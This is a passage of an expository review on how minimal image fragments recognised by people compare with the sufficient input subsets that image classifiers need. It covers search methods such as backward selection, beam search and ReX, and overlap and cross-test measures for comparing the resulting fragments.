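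The patients then saw the whole objects, and then the sub-minimal images again. Recognition of these images rose by 78 percentage points, almost to the level of the minimal ones, and brain activity changed mostly in the temporal lobe. Each block contained only two kinds of object, so patients could have guessed between two recent answers. But the result suggests that a sub-minimal fragment can contain enough information for people to match it to an object they already have in mind, even when they couldn't identify the object from the fragment alone.

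### Concept or eye

On the interpretation account, people recognise a horse's head by its parts and their arrangement, and recognition drops sharply when too little of that structure remains. If this is right, a model that gives the same answer on both sides of the drop is probably relying on something else, which would be evidence that its concept of a horse differs from people's.

The eye account attributes the drop to how people take in an image. An ordinary image classifier receives all the pixels at once, without eye movements. If the human drop depends on eye movements, a model could have the same concept as people and still not show the drop. Slow recognition is consistent with both accounts, because checking parts and scanning a picture both take time.

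The interpretation account currently has better support, mainly because changing a single relation in a fragment can greatly reduce recognition. But the two accounts are compatible, since people may need to move their eyes to find the parts they then interpret.

The patients' improvement also matters for a fair comparison with models. They presumably already knew what a horse was, so their first failure to recognise a sub-minimal horse does not show that the fragment lacked usable information. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, which makes its task more like that of a patient who has just seen the whole horse. Researchers comparing the human and model drops should therefore also test a separate group of people who choose from the model's list.

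To separate the two accounts more directly, researchers could repeat the search for minimal fragments while stabilising the image on the retina. Gruber and colleagues stabilised only minimal fragments, for which recognition was already down to 30 percent, so it could not have fallen by more than another 30 points. A new search would start from whole pictures and find the smallest patches that people can recognise without scanning. If recognition still dropped suddenly, but at a larger patch size, eye movements would affect how much of an object people need to see but would not cause the sudden drop. If recognition declined gradually instead, the sudden drop seen in normal viewing would be weaker evidence about human concepts, and its absence in a model would be weaker evidence of a difference between the model and people.

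## Finding the smallest inputs that keep a model's decision

In the human search, every answer takes up a person's time, and each person may judge only one version of a picture. An ordinary classifier processes an image in a fraction of a second, and earlier images don't affect its output, so researchers can test hundreds of thousands of versions of one photograph and remove single pixels instead of whole edges.

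Carter and colleagues call a model-minimal fragment a sufficient input subset. Let *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) be the model's confidence that input *x* belongs to class *c*. Let *x*<sub>S</sub> be a copy of the input that keeps the features in a set *S* and has the baseline fill everywhere else. *S* is a sufficient input subset if

*f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*<sub>S</sub>) ≥ τ

and no smaller set inside *S* also meets this condition. The researcher chooses the threshold τ. The features can be pixels, words or the bases in a DNA sequence.

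The definition makes sense only if the whole input reaches τ and the baseline fill alone does not. If the model already answers "bird" for a completely blank image, the smallest sufficient set is empty, so it is worth testing the blank image before starting a search.

### Four features, four minimal sets

Suppose an input has four features, a, b, c and d, worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 points. The model gives its answer when the features that haven't been blanked out total at least 4 points.

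No single feature is enough. Of the six possible pairs, {a, b} and {a, c} have 5 points, and {a, d} and {b, c} have 4. The other two pairs have only 3, which is too few. Every larger set contains one of the four successful pairs, so those pairs are the only minimal sets.

The sets {a, d} and {b, c} share no features, so no feature belongs to all four sets. Someone who saw only {a, d} might conclude that b and c do not matter to the model, although b and c alone are enough to keep its decision.

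### Backward selection

Carter and colleagues search for a sufficient input subset by removing features in order of how little the model needs them:

1. Blank each remaining feature in turn, restoring it before trying the next, and record the model's confidence each time.
2. Permanently blank the feature whose loss reduces confidence the least, and add it to a list.
3. Repeat until every feature is blank.
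4. Go through the list backwards, restoring the most recently removed feature first, until confidence reaches τ. The restored features are the fragment.

In the four-feature example, the search removes d first, because it is worth the least, then b and c in either order, because they are tied, and finally a. It then adds features back in reverse order. Feature a alone gives 3 points, and the next feature brings the total to 5, so the search returns {a, b} or {a, c}, depending on how it breaks the tie. It can never return {a, d} or {b, c}, because it always removes d first and a last.

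The search continues after confidence falls below the threshold because confidence may recover. In one test on a handwritten 9, with a threshold of 0.7, confidence fell below the threshold and later rose above it, so stopping at the first dip would have produced a larger fragment than necessary.

Working backwards also helps with features that matter only in combination. If two features do nothing separately but are decisive together, a search that starts from a blank image and adds one feature at a time has no basis for picking either. Backward selection starts with both present, so removing either one reveals its effect.

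The method guarantees only that removing any single feature from the fragment takes the model below the threshold, but removing several at once might not.

To find more fragments, Carter and colleagues blank the first one and search the remaining features, repeating this until what is left no longer reaches τ. Blanking all the fragments found is therefore certain to change the decision. But the search may not find as many separate fragments as possible. In the example, blanking {a, b} leaves only c and d, which total 3 points, so the search stops at one fragment and misses the separate pairs {a, d} and {b, c}.

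### From billions of queries to hundreds

With *p* features, the first round takes *p* queries, the next takes *p* − 1, and so on, for a total of *p*(*p* + 1)/2, which grows with the square of *p*. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so it needs about 525,000 queries. Carter and colleagues ran these in 30 to 60 seconds.

ImageNet is a widely used collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At 299 by 299 pixels, each photograph has 89,401 pixels and needs about 4 billion queries, which would take roughly three to five days even at the CIFAR-10 speed.

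For these images, Carter and colleagues developed Batched Gradient SIS. It computes a gradient, which estimates for all pixels at once how the model's confidence would change if each faded slightly towards the baseline fill, so the program doesn't have to test each pixel by blanking it separately. The program blanks the *k* pixels that seem least useful, recomputes the gradient and repeats. An image of *p* pixels takes about *p*/*k* gradient computations. With *k* = 100, one photograph needs 895, and the researchers could process 32 photographs in one to two minutes.

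This faster method may produce larger fragments than ordinary backward selection. A gradient estimates the effect of changing a pixel slightly, not of removing it completely, and does not show the combined effect of removing 100 pixels. The program also restores pixels in blocks of 100, so some may be in the fragment only because they share a block with useful ones. The fragments are always sufficient, because the program checks them with the model.

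The search method can also affect where the fragments lie. On ImageNet, the batched search found pixels concentrated along the borders of the photographs, and Carter and colleagues concluded that the model relies heavily on backgrounds. Some of this concentration may come from the search, however. On CIFAR-10, the same search also favoured the edges, even when it removed one pixel at a time, while ordinary backward selection produced a different pattern.

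Even tie-breaking can affect which pixels are kept. For one CIFAR-10 network, backward selection kept many pixels along the bottom border. When the researchers broke ties at random, it kept pixels closer to the centre.

### Crops, beams and responsibility

A simpler approach is to test every square crop. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains about 3.8 million of them, counting all sizes and positions, and skipping some sizes or positions reduces the number. A crop is minimal if the model accepts it but rejects every smaller crop inside it. An exhaustive search can identify minimal crops exactly, but only among squares.

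Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, used beam search, which builds several candidate fragments in parallel. They divided each ImageNet photograph into a grid of 49 patches and used a heat map of important regions to choose the starting patches. In each round, the search tried adding promising patches to every candidate and kept the combinations with the highest model confidence. It stopped when the candidates reached 90 percent of the model's confidence for the whole photograph. For about 80 percent of the photographs, 10 patches or fewer were enough.

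*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) replaced the grid with irregular regions that follow the colours and edges in the picture. It matched these regions to named parts, so a fragment might be described as "head, wing, beak". This makes model fragments easier to compare with the parts people name, although mistakes in the matching carry over into the comparison.

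*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, a program that ranks pixels by their causal responsibility for the model's answer. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), if one part of an image is sufficient by itself for the answer, its pixels have responsibility 1. If the smallest sufficient combination has five parts, the pixels in each have responsibility 1/5.

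ReX works as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and test every combination of them, with the rest blanked.
2. Give each rectangle responsibility according to the smallest successful combination that includes it.
3. Divide the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeat. While dividing one rectangle, keep the others in the combination visible.
4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
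5. Repeat the process from new random divisions, 20 times by default, and average the results.
6. Starting with a blank image, add pixels from the highest responsibility to the lowest until the original class returns.

The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and processing a photograph takes about six seconds. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies ReX to medical images.

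The four-feature example shows how much the result depends on the search:

| Search | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Backward selection | {a, b} or {a, c} |
| Crops, if the features lie in a row in the order a, b, c, d | {a, b} and {b, c} |
| Beam search with four candidates | All four minimal sets |
| Adding features in order of exact responsibility | Any one of the four, or a set of three |

In the last row, every feature belongs to a sufficient pair, so all four have responsibility 1/2 and the ranking can't separate them. If b and d come first, they give only 3 points, so the program adds a third feature. The result is sufficient but not minimal. This happens in a third of the possible orders. Exact ties should be rarer in real images, because ReX averages over many divisions. But ReX never checks whether a pixel it added early has since become unnecessary, so its fragments are only approximately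 minimal.

### Why exact minimal sets are intractable

A CIFAR-10 image has 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible sets of pixels, a number with 309 digits. The whole image is enough to keep the model's decision, but it is hard to prove that a fragment contains no smaller fragment that would also keep it.

Adding pixels can destroy a real classifier's answer, as the ladybug that turned into a newt showed. Removing each pixel in turn is therefore not enough to show that no smaller set would work. In principle, any subset of a fragment could be sufficient even if every larger subset containing it fails, so a researcher with access only to the model's answers would have to test them all. A fragment of 50 pixels has about 10<sup>15</sup> subsets, which would take about 36 years to test at a million queries per second.

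Finding the smallest input remains hard in general even when researchers can look inside the model. Kelly and Chockler describe the decision problem as co-NP-complete. A counterexample, here a smaller set that also works, is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to show that none exists. Kelly and colleagues, following a result for an earlier and more general definition, instead call the problem DP-complete, a related category that combines two kinds of hard question. Under either description, an efficient exact method for all classifiers would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Researchers therefore use approximations or search only a small set of candidates, such as crops or patches.

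### Pixels or crops

Searching by pixel puts the fewest limits on the fragment, which can be tiny, scattered and of any shape. Carter and colleagues prefer this because they want to report what the model can use, without favouring shapes that look sensible to people. Kelly and colleagues also argue against patches, because a fragment that is minimal on a grid can still contain many unnecessary pixels.

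Crops are better for a direct comparison with human-minimal fragments, because both searches then cover the same kinds of shape. Crops also need no baseline fill, since the researcher can enlarge them to fill the model's input, but this changes the object's scale and sharpness.

A sensible plan is to use crops to compare people and models, and subsets of pixels to test whether evidence that crops cannot isolate is also enough for the model's decision.

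### Threshold or top class

ReX's top-class rule matches how people usually use a classifier, and it works for images on which the model was never very confident. But it also accepts fragments that the model classifies with almost no confidence, like the washbasin one.

A fixed threshold excludes such cases, but it also excludes many images. Only 23,080 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs reached a confidence of 0.9 with the network that Carter and colleagues tested, so the results describe fewer than half of them. The meaning of a threshold also depends on calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right. Before calibration, one CIFAR-10 network was at least 99 percent confident on 9,048 test images, and the fragments covered 2.2 percent of the image on average. After calibration, only 23 images reached that confidence, and the fragments covered 8.3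 percent.

Shitole and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the model's confidence on the whole image, which keeps more images in the test. Kelly and colleagues object that a fragment can then pass even if the model labels it differently. Suppose a model labels a photograph "eagle" with confidence 0.3. The threshold is then 0.27, and a fragment passes with 0.28 for "eagle" even if "kite" scores 0.6. A threshold above 0.5 avoids this when the confidences add up to 1, because no other class can then score higher.

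Kelly and Chockler combine the two criteria by requiring that the original class rank first and keep a chosen share of its original confidence. Stricter criteria can require much larger fragments. On average across three networks, ReX needed about 4 percent of the image to restore the class, but about 53 percent for a fragment that matched the original confidence and whose removal also changed the answer. The combined rule is the safest default, and repeating the search at several thresholds shows whether a conclusion depends on the one chosen.

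### What goes in the blank space

The baseline fill is part of the image the model receives, so it can create or destroy evidence. Suppose that in the four-feature example, blanking one or more features leaves an artificial edge that adds 1 point in total. Feature a is then sufficient alone, and the minimal sets become {a}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Of these four sets, only {b, c} was minimal before.

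A fill of zero can refer to different colours in different papers. It means black if the researchers applied it before normalising the image. Many programs normalise by subtracting the average colour of the dataset, and zero then stands for that average, which is usually greyish. Anyone repeating an experiment needs to know at which stage the researchers applied the fill.

Carter and colleagues filled each gap with the dataset average, which is simple, gives the same result every time and carries little information about any class. They also tried sampling values from other inputs, which had roughly the same effect on predictions but is slower and adds randomness.

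Blur avoids the hard edges that a uniform fill creates. When Shitole and colleagues filled the hidden areas with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph instead of black, small fragments were sufficient for more of the images. They suggest that the edges around black patches had been lowering the model's confidence. Another possibility is that the blur still contains useful information, such as the colour of the sky or the rough shape of a bird. People can recognise some whole objects when they are blurred, so a model might too.

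Kelly and Chockler's stricter definition requires the model to give the fragment the same class under several fills. One fill could be another photograph, with the fragment laid on top. Testing several fills requires more queries and will tend to produce larger fragments, but it makes the result much less likely to depend on a particular fill.

### One fragment or many

A single fragment is quick to find and easy to compare. It shows that the model can decide on that evidence, but not that the model needs it or would reject a different fragment. If people rely on b and c in the four-feature example, backward selection will make the model look different from people, even though the model also accepts that pair.

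Real images often have several fragments too. Chockler and colleagues found four separate ones in a photograph of a starfish. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 fragments per image when fragments may not share any patches, and 4.51 when two fragments may share one. These averages do not fit their own breakdown, in which 79 percent of images have just one fragment when no overlap is allowed. The breakdown still implies that at least 18 percent have two or more. The number of fragments also depends on the images used, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* reports no images with multiple fragments in its datasets.

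Seeing more than one fragment can help people predict what a model will do. Shitole and colleagues showed 60 students pairs of partly covered photographs and asked which one the model would classify more confidently. Students with a diagram of several fragments and their parts answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly on average, compared with about 5.4 for those with an ordinary heat map. Scores were lower when the diagram was not interactive, so the number of fragments does not explain the whole advantage.

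A comparison with people works best when it includes as many fragments as resources allow. The cross-test is still necessary because no practical search is sure to find them all.

### Are blanked images too unfamiliar?

The most serious objection to these methods is that a photograph with 95 percent of its pixels blanked is unlike anything in the training set. Training does not ensure a sensible output for such an image, and most classifiers must assign one of their classes even if none fits. The fragment may therefore show how the model responds to strange inputs, not what it uses to classify ordinary photographs.

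The search makes this worse because backward selection tries half a million versions of a CIFAR-10 image and always keeps the one with the highest confidence, so it is likely to find any odd pattern that triggers the right answer. Carter and colleagues point out that the visible pixels are unaltered, unlike those in adversarial images, which someone has changed to fool a model. But blanking some pixels and not others also creates a pattern, and the model may respond to it.

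Chockler and colleagues argue that a partly covered photograph is a valid image, since real objects often block the view. This argument is convincing for a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, but much less so for 50 scattered pixels on a plain background.

Kelly and colleagues reply that models still respond sensibly to blanked images, because the fragments usually overlap with the object. In photographs where people had outlined the objects, Chockler and colleagues found that, on average, about 64 percent of a ResNet50 fragment lay inside the outline. That is hard to explain if the responses are arbitrary. However, the fragments' location only partly supports the method, because Carter and colleagues found ImageNet fragments that lay mostly outside the object, including one for "pizza" that consisted largely of the plate and table.

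Sparse images do not automatically produce the right answer, which rules out the simplest version of the objection. In a control, the CIFAR-10 networks that did so well on the 5 percent of pixels chosen by backward selection scored only about 10 percent on a random 5 percent, which is no better than guessing.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. These networks were almost as accurate on selected pixels from new images as ordinary networks are on whole images. The researchers conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns in the data, not just quirks of one model.

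A problem with this argument is that the first network chose the pixels to support its own prediction, so their arrangement may reveal that prediction to the new network. One result suggests that this happened. A small network, ResNet20, reached 92.5 percent accuracy when trained and tested on whole images. With only the 5 percent of pixels chosen by a stronger network, ResNet18, it reached 94.9 percent, about the same as ResNet18 itself. It is hard to see why removing 95 percent of the image would help unless the selection revealed the stronger network's predictions. Training a network on the positions of the selected pixels, without their colours, would test this directly.

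Training networks on random pixels avoids the problem, because a random choice of pixels cannot reveal the answer. Given a random 10 percent of each image's pixels, an ImageNet network trained on whole photographs classified 0.75 percent of images correctly. A network of the same design trained on such sparse images reached 64.5 percent. The sparse pixels therefore contained much information that the ordinary network could not use. This partly supports the objection, because when a model fails to recognise a fragment, the cause may be the unfamiliar format rather than a lack of evidence.

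Another response is to make blanked images more familiar to the network. Carter and colleagues trained networks with input dropout, which blanked a random 20 percent of the pixels in each image. The sufficient fragments became larger, though they call this only a partial remedy. Blanking 20 percent of the pixels is far from blanking 95 percent, so a better test would train the network with every level of blanking. Even then, the results would apply to the retrained network, which may use different evidence from the original.

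Researchers can test the original model by checking each fragment with several fills for the removed pixels, including unrelated photographs. They can also run the same search for a wrong class. If a few pixels from an eagle photograph can produce a confident "frog" as easily as a confident "bird", researchers can learn little from the "bird" fragment about how the model recognises birds. If so few pixels produce a confident answer only for the correct class, the strangeness of the input is a much weaker explanation for that confidence.

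## Measuring whether two sets of fragments match

The two searches produce two sets of fragments to compare, either from people and a model or from two models. Fragments can match in one respect and differ in another, so researchers use several scores. For example, two fragments may be the same size but lie in different places, or they may share no pixels but each be enough for both systems to recognise the image.

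In the formulas below, *A* and *B* are two systems' fragments of the same image, |*A*| is the number of pixels in *A*, and *N* is the number of pixels in the whole image.

### Recognition gap

The recognition gap measures how suddenly recognition fails. If *R*(*m*) is the recognition rate of a minimal fragment and *R*(*d*) is the rate of one of its descendants, then

gap = *R*(*m*) − *R*(*d*)

Ullman and colleagues use the descendant with the lowest rate, while *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* uses the one with the highest. The search stops only where the rate crosses the criterion, so the gap is always above zero and only its size is informative.

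With a single model, confidence can replace *R*. *Five points to check* used the confidence of BagNet-33, a network that classifies images from small patches, in a search much like the human one. On the picture of the glasses, the network's confidence fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step, and the average gap on the original pictures was 0.99. Ullman and colleagues had found an average gap of only 0.14 when they tested other models on crops that were minimal for people. The size of the gap therefore depends on both the system and the fragments, and two systems can both have a gap near 1 on completely different parts of a picture.

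### Overlap

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared pixels by the number of pixels in either fragment:

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The Dice score divides the shared pixels by the average size of the two fragments:

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

IoU and the Dice score are both 0 if the fragments share no pixels and 1 if they are identical. If two fragments have 100 pixels each and share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33, and the Dice score is 100/200, or 0.50.

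IoU and Dice always rank pairs of fragments in the same order, because Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). But Dice is higher than IoU except when both are 0 or 1, so scores from different papers need to be converted to the same measure before they are compared. For example, the IoU of under 6 percent that Srivastava and colleagues report between people and networks corresponds to a Dice score of under about 11 percent.

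Both scores also depend on size. If one fragment covers 5 percent of an image and lies entirely inside another that covers 25 percent, the Dice score is only 0.33. Reporting the share of the smaller fragment that lies inside the larger one, here 100 percent, shows that the low score comes from the difference in size.

The measured match also depends on what the sets contain. Srivastava and colleagues record a network's results as a map in which each pixel stands for the crop centred on it. Two 40-pixel-wide crops that are one pixel apart share almost all their content, but they are separate points on this map, so they count as having no overlap.

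### Distance and size

The Hausdorff distance shows how far apart two fragments are. For every pixel in each fragment, the researcher finds the nearest pixel in the other fragment, and the largest of these distances is the score:

*H*(*A*, *B*) = max( max<sub>a in A</sub> min<sub>b in B</sub> *d*(*a*, *b*), max<sub>b in B</sub> min<sub>a in A</sub> *d*(*a*, *b*) )

Here *d* is the distance between two pixels. The Hausdorff distance distinguishes fragments that are close together from fragments at opposite ends of the image, even when both pairs have a Dice score of 0. In the seashell photograph that Kelly and colleagues tested, ResNet152's fragment had a Dice score of 0 with another model's and a Hausdorff distance of about 156. Two sets of scattered pixels with no pixels in common would also have a Dice score of 0, but their Hausdorff distance would be 1 if every pixel in each set were directly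 beside a pixel in the other.

A single stray pixel can determine the Hausdorff distance. If two fragments consist of the same 1,000 pixels and one gains an extra pixel 150 pixels away, the Dice score stays above 0.999, but the Hausdorff distance rises from 0 to 150. Using the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the maximum makes the Hausdorff distance more stable. Dividing it by the image's diagonal also makes it comparable between models that take images of different sizes.

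Relative size is |*A*| / *N*, the share of the image that a fragment covers. It is easy to compute but depends heavily on the search. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, looked for small sufficient sets of patches in 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 49 patches. They compared several convolutional networks, which build up their analysis from small neighbourhoods of pixels, with transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. When a blurred copy of the image filled the gaps, the transformer Swin-T needed 8.0 patches on average and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T needed 6.1. When zeros filled the gaps, both needed 7.0.

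Fragment size does not reliably show whether an answer is correct either. Kelly and colleagues found that fragments covered about 2.6 percentage points more of the image when the model's answer was wrong. But Carter and colleagues found that fragments were smaller for wrong answers on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different models, images and stopping rules, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

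### Cross-test accuracy

Cross-test accuracy shows whether one system can use the other's evidence:

*C*(A→B) = the share of system A's fragments that system B names correctly

The researcher also needs *C*(B→A), which can be very different from *C*(A→B). A high score means little if the receiving system would give the same answer to almost anything, so the test should include random fragments of the same size.

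Jiang and colleagues used a version based on confidence. They ranked the regions of each photograph by their importance to one network, then revealed them in that order over a blurred copy while a second network classified the result. The average confidence of the second network along the way is *s*. Networks differ in their usual confidence, so the researchers rescaled this to

(*s* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*)

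where *t* is the second network's average confidence on whole photographs and *b* is its average on fully blurred ones.

ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 on the regions that mattered to VGG19, an older convolutional network, but VGG19 scored only 0.65 on ConvNeXt-T's regions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older networks use fewer features, which are probably a subset of those that newer networks use. The gap could also arise because VGG19 performs worse on incomplete images. It scored 0.94 on its own regions, so it can handle some incomplete images, but those were the regions that suited it best.

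### Identical systems, different fragments

The four-feature example shows why overlap cannot replace the cross-test. Features a, b, c and d are worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 points, and the system gives its answer when the visible features total at least 4. Suppose we search two identical copies of this system and find the fragment {a, d} for one and {b, c} for the other. The fragments share no features, so their IoU and Dice score are both 0. But each fragment totals 4 points, so each copy gives its answer when shown the other's fragment and passes the cross-test.

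This is the worst case, but the average is not much better. If each search returns one of the four minimal sets at random, the average Dice score between the identical copies is 0.56. Two random pairs of features would average 0.50, so the Dice score barely distinguishes identical copies from random pairs. Cross-test accuracy distinguishes them better, at 100 percent for the copies and 67 percent for random pairs.

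Now suppose a more lenient system values the features in the same way but needs only 3 points. Its minimal sets are {a}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. It accepts all four of the stricter system's fragments, but the stricter system accepts only one of its four, {b, c}. Cross-test accuracy is therefore 100 percent in one direction and 25 percent in the other. Testing only the first direction would make the systems look identical. They value the same features and differ only in strictness, and something similar could explain VGG19's low score on ConvNeXt-T's regions.

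If adding features never destroys an answer, and the researcher has found every minimal fragment, then a score of 100 percent in both directions proves that the two systems accept exactly the same parts of that input. But adding features can destroy a real network's answer, as the ladybug example showed, and searches rarely find every minimal fragment. For real networks, a perfect score is therefore good evidence that the two systems accept the same parts, but it doesn't prove it.

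Real networks can often recognise the same image from any of several fragments that do not overlap. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, searched 3,923 ImageNet photographs for separate fragments that were each sufficient for one network, ResNet50. About 92 percent of the photographs had at least two. When a fragment also had to keep 90 percent of the model's original confidence, the figure fell to 48 percent. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports only about 30 percent with the same confidence rule, even though its fragments could share one patch out of 49. The figure depends on the search, but in all these cases comparing a network with itself could give an overlap score of zero.

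Chockler and colleagues found three fragments of a photograph of a tennis player that were each enough for ResNet50 to label it "racket". Two include part of the racket. The third shows part of the player's shorts, and the model's confidence is slightly higher for it, at 0.25 compared with about 0.23 for the others. If people needed to see the racket, the overlap between their fragment and the model's could be substantial or zero, depending on which of the three the search returned.

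A fairer overlap score uses all the fragments found. For each of A's fragments, the researcher takes the highest Dice score with any of B's, averages the results, and then does the same from B to A. Identical systems score 1 if both collections are complete. Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of pixels, so researchers usually can't find them all.

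| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition gap | How suddenly recognition fails as a fragment shrinks | Where the fragment is and what it shows |
| IoU and Dice | Whether two particular fragments share pixels | Whether each system could also use the other's fragment |
| Hausdorff distance | Whether any part of one fragment is far from the other | Whether the rest of the two fragments coincide |
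| Relative size | How much of the image a fragment covers | Which part it covers |
| Cross-test accuracy | Whether one system can use the other's evidence | Whether it relies on that evidence in whole images, and whether a failure comes from the format |

### What chance would score

Two random fragments will usually share some pixels. If one covers a share *p* of the image and the other a share *q*, they share *pqN* pixels on average. The expected Dice score is therefore

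2*pqN* / (*pN* + *qN*) = 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*)

Large fragments overlap more by chance than small ones. The expected Dice score for two fragments is 0.05 if each covers 5 percent of an image and 0.25 if each covers 25 percent.

This matters when models' fragments differ greatly in size. Kelly and colleagues searched 1,000 ImageNet photographs with each of 15 models and kept the top-ranked fragment. The models came from two families of transformers (EVA and ViT) and three families of convolutional networks (ConvNext, ResNet and Inception). The average fragment covered about 5 percent of the image for the models with the smallest fragments, which belonged to the ConvNext and EVA families, and about 25 percent for one of the Inception models.

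The researchers then compared the most accurate model from each family on photographs that all five classified correctly. Average Dice scores between families ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. In a photograph of a pinwheel, only two of the five models' fragments shared any pixels.

The table compares four of these scores with reference values calculated from each model's average fragment size. The reference values are approximate because fragment sizes vary from image to image.

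| Pair of models | Observed Dice | Random sets, whole image | Random sets, same half of the image | Smaller set entirely inside the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext and ViT Large | 0.304 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| EVA Giant and ConvNext | 0.287 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| ResNet152 and Inception | 0.282 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| EVA Giant and Inception | 0.141 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The pair EVA Giant and ConvNext has almost the same Dice score as the pair ResNet152 and Inception, but its score is nearly five times what random sets would get, compared with only about 1.6 times for ResNet152 and Inception. EVA Giant and Inception have the lowest score, partly because EVA Giant's fragments are so small. Even if they always lay inside Inception's, the score would be only about 0.38. The actual score is about 18 percent of the way from chance to this maximum, the same share as for ResNet152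 and Inception.

The true chance level is higher than the formula gives, because ImageNet objects are often near the centre of the photograph. If two models' fragments always fell at random within the same half of the image, the expected Dice scores would double. The expected score for ResNet152 and Inception would then be 0.35, which is above the observed 0.282, so fragments clustering near the middle could explain all their overlap. Clustering could not easily explain the overlap between EVA Giant and ConvNext, because their fragments would have to fall within the same fifth of the image to overlap that much by chance.

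A better way to estimate chance agreement is to compare one model's fragment of a photograph with the other model's fragment of a different photograph. This keeps the fragments' real sizes, shapes and tendency to be near the centre, but removes any match that depends on the particular picture. Researchers can also compare the models' fragments with ones placed at random within the object's outline, to test whether they match more closely than the object's location alone would explain.

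The other measures do not always agree with the Dice score. EVA Giant's fragments overlapped more with ConvNext's than with ResNet152's (0.287 compared with 0.165), but they were also farther from ConvNext's by average Hausdorff distance (99.5 compared with 85.5).

### How well people match people and models match models

A score of 1 is rarely a realistic target, because even two copies of a model that differ only in their random starting values may not reach it. The score between such copies shows how much agreement to expect from systems with the same design and training data.

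On Jiang and colleagues' confidence-based cross-test, copies of the same design scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on average. Two copies of Swin-T scored 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Swin-T scored almost as high, 0.82, on regions from VGG19, a very different network. VGG19 scored 0.72 on Swin-T's regions, which again shows why the test should be run in both directions.

Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets transferred far less well. Their retrained copy of ResNet18 reached 25.8 percent accuracy on the pixels on which the original reached 94.8 percent. Two networks with different designs, ResNet20 and VGG16, reached 29.2 and 27.5 percent. By this measure, the retrained copy was no closer to the original than the networks with different designs were.

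Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that a network could learn to rely on. The search may also have picked out combinations of pixels that exploit the quirks of one network. Either way, failure on these subsets is weak evidence that a person or a model has a different concept, because a copy of the same network fails on them too.

Jiang and colleagues' scores were higher partly because the tests differed. Carter and colleagues showed only 5 percent of the pixels, often scattered. Jiang and colleagues revealed larger regions and continued until the whole photograph was visible, so every network got some of its score from nearly complete images. A network shown the regions in random order would also score well above zero, and that score would be the right chance level for their test.

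Cross-tests between networks need two further precautions. The researcher should first check how well each network classifies its own fragments. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 classified 76 percent of whole photographs correctly but only 45 percent from its own top 10 percent of pixels, so another network's failure on those pixels would not be surprising. The researcher should also avoid training the receiving network on the fragments, because ResNet20 clearly failed on subsets of this kind but passed after being trained on them.

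In follow-up studies by Benoni, Gruber and their colleagues, new viewers named 69 to 80 percent of the human-minimal fragments when they had a few seconds or unlimited time to look. This range is a human baseline for the cross-test, so a model that names 75 percent of the same fragments does about as well as another group of people.

To measure how much the fragments found by different groups of people overlap, a researcher would need to run two complete searches with separate groups of viewers and calculate the Dice score between the two groups' fragments. Ullman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between two halves of their viewers, but it cannot replace this score because it compares recognition rates rather than the positions of fragments.

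With both levels in hand, a researcher can rescale the score between people and a model:

(score − chance) / (agreement − chance)

A result of 0 means the model matches people no better than chance, and 1 means it matches them as well as people match each other. The scale works well only if these two levels of agreement are far apart. With Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets, just 16 percentage points separate a retrained copy from guessing, so a difference of 4 points in accuracy would move the result by a quarter of the scale.

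## Giving models the fragments people need

Ullman and colleagues collected human-minimal fragments partly to test computer models on them, and they tried five kinds. HMAX imitates the stages of processing in the visual areas of the primate brain, and the other four were among the best computer vision programs of the time. The deformable part model detects an object's parts in a flexible arrangement. Another program describes each region by the directions of its edges and passes the result to a standard classifier. An extended bag-of-words model counts small local patterns. The fifth kind, deep convolutional networks, is the only one that resembles models in wide use today.

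### Matching the model to the human rate

These models score how well an image fits a class, so the researchers needed a threshold to turn scores into answers. A very strict threshold rejects both minimal and sub-minimal fragments, and a very lenient one accepts both. Either would make the recognition gap close to zero, whatever the model had learned.

Ullman and colleagues therefore set each threshold so that the model accepted the same share of minimal fragments as people did. For the picture of the eye, the human rate was 81 percent, so they chose a threshold at which the model accepted about 81 percent of the eye's minimal fragments. They then counted how many sub-minimal fragments passed the same threshold.

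This fixes one of the two rates in advance, so the gap depends only on the other. For the eye, a model with a gap of 0.71 would accept 10 percent of the sub-minimal fragments, and one with a gap of 0.14 would accept 67 percent.

Ullman and colleagues found that the average gap in recognition between fragments that people could name and fragments that they could not was 0.71 ± 0.05 for people and 0.14 ± 0.24 for the models. The spread for the models is larger than their average, so their gap must have varied widely from case to case, but on average they barely distinguished the two kinds of fragment.

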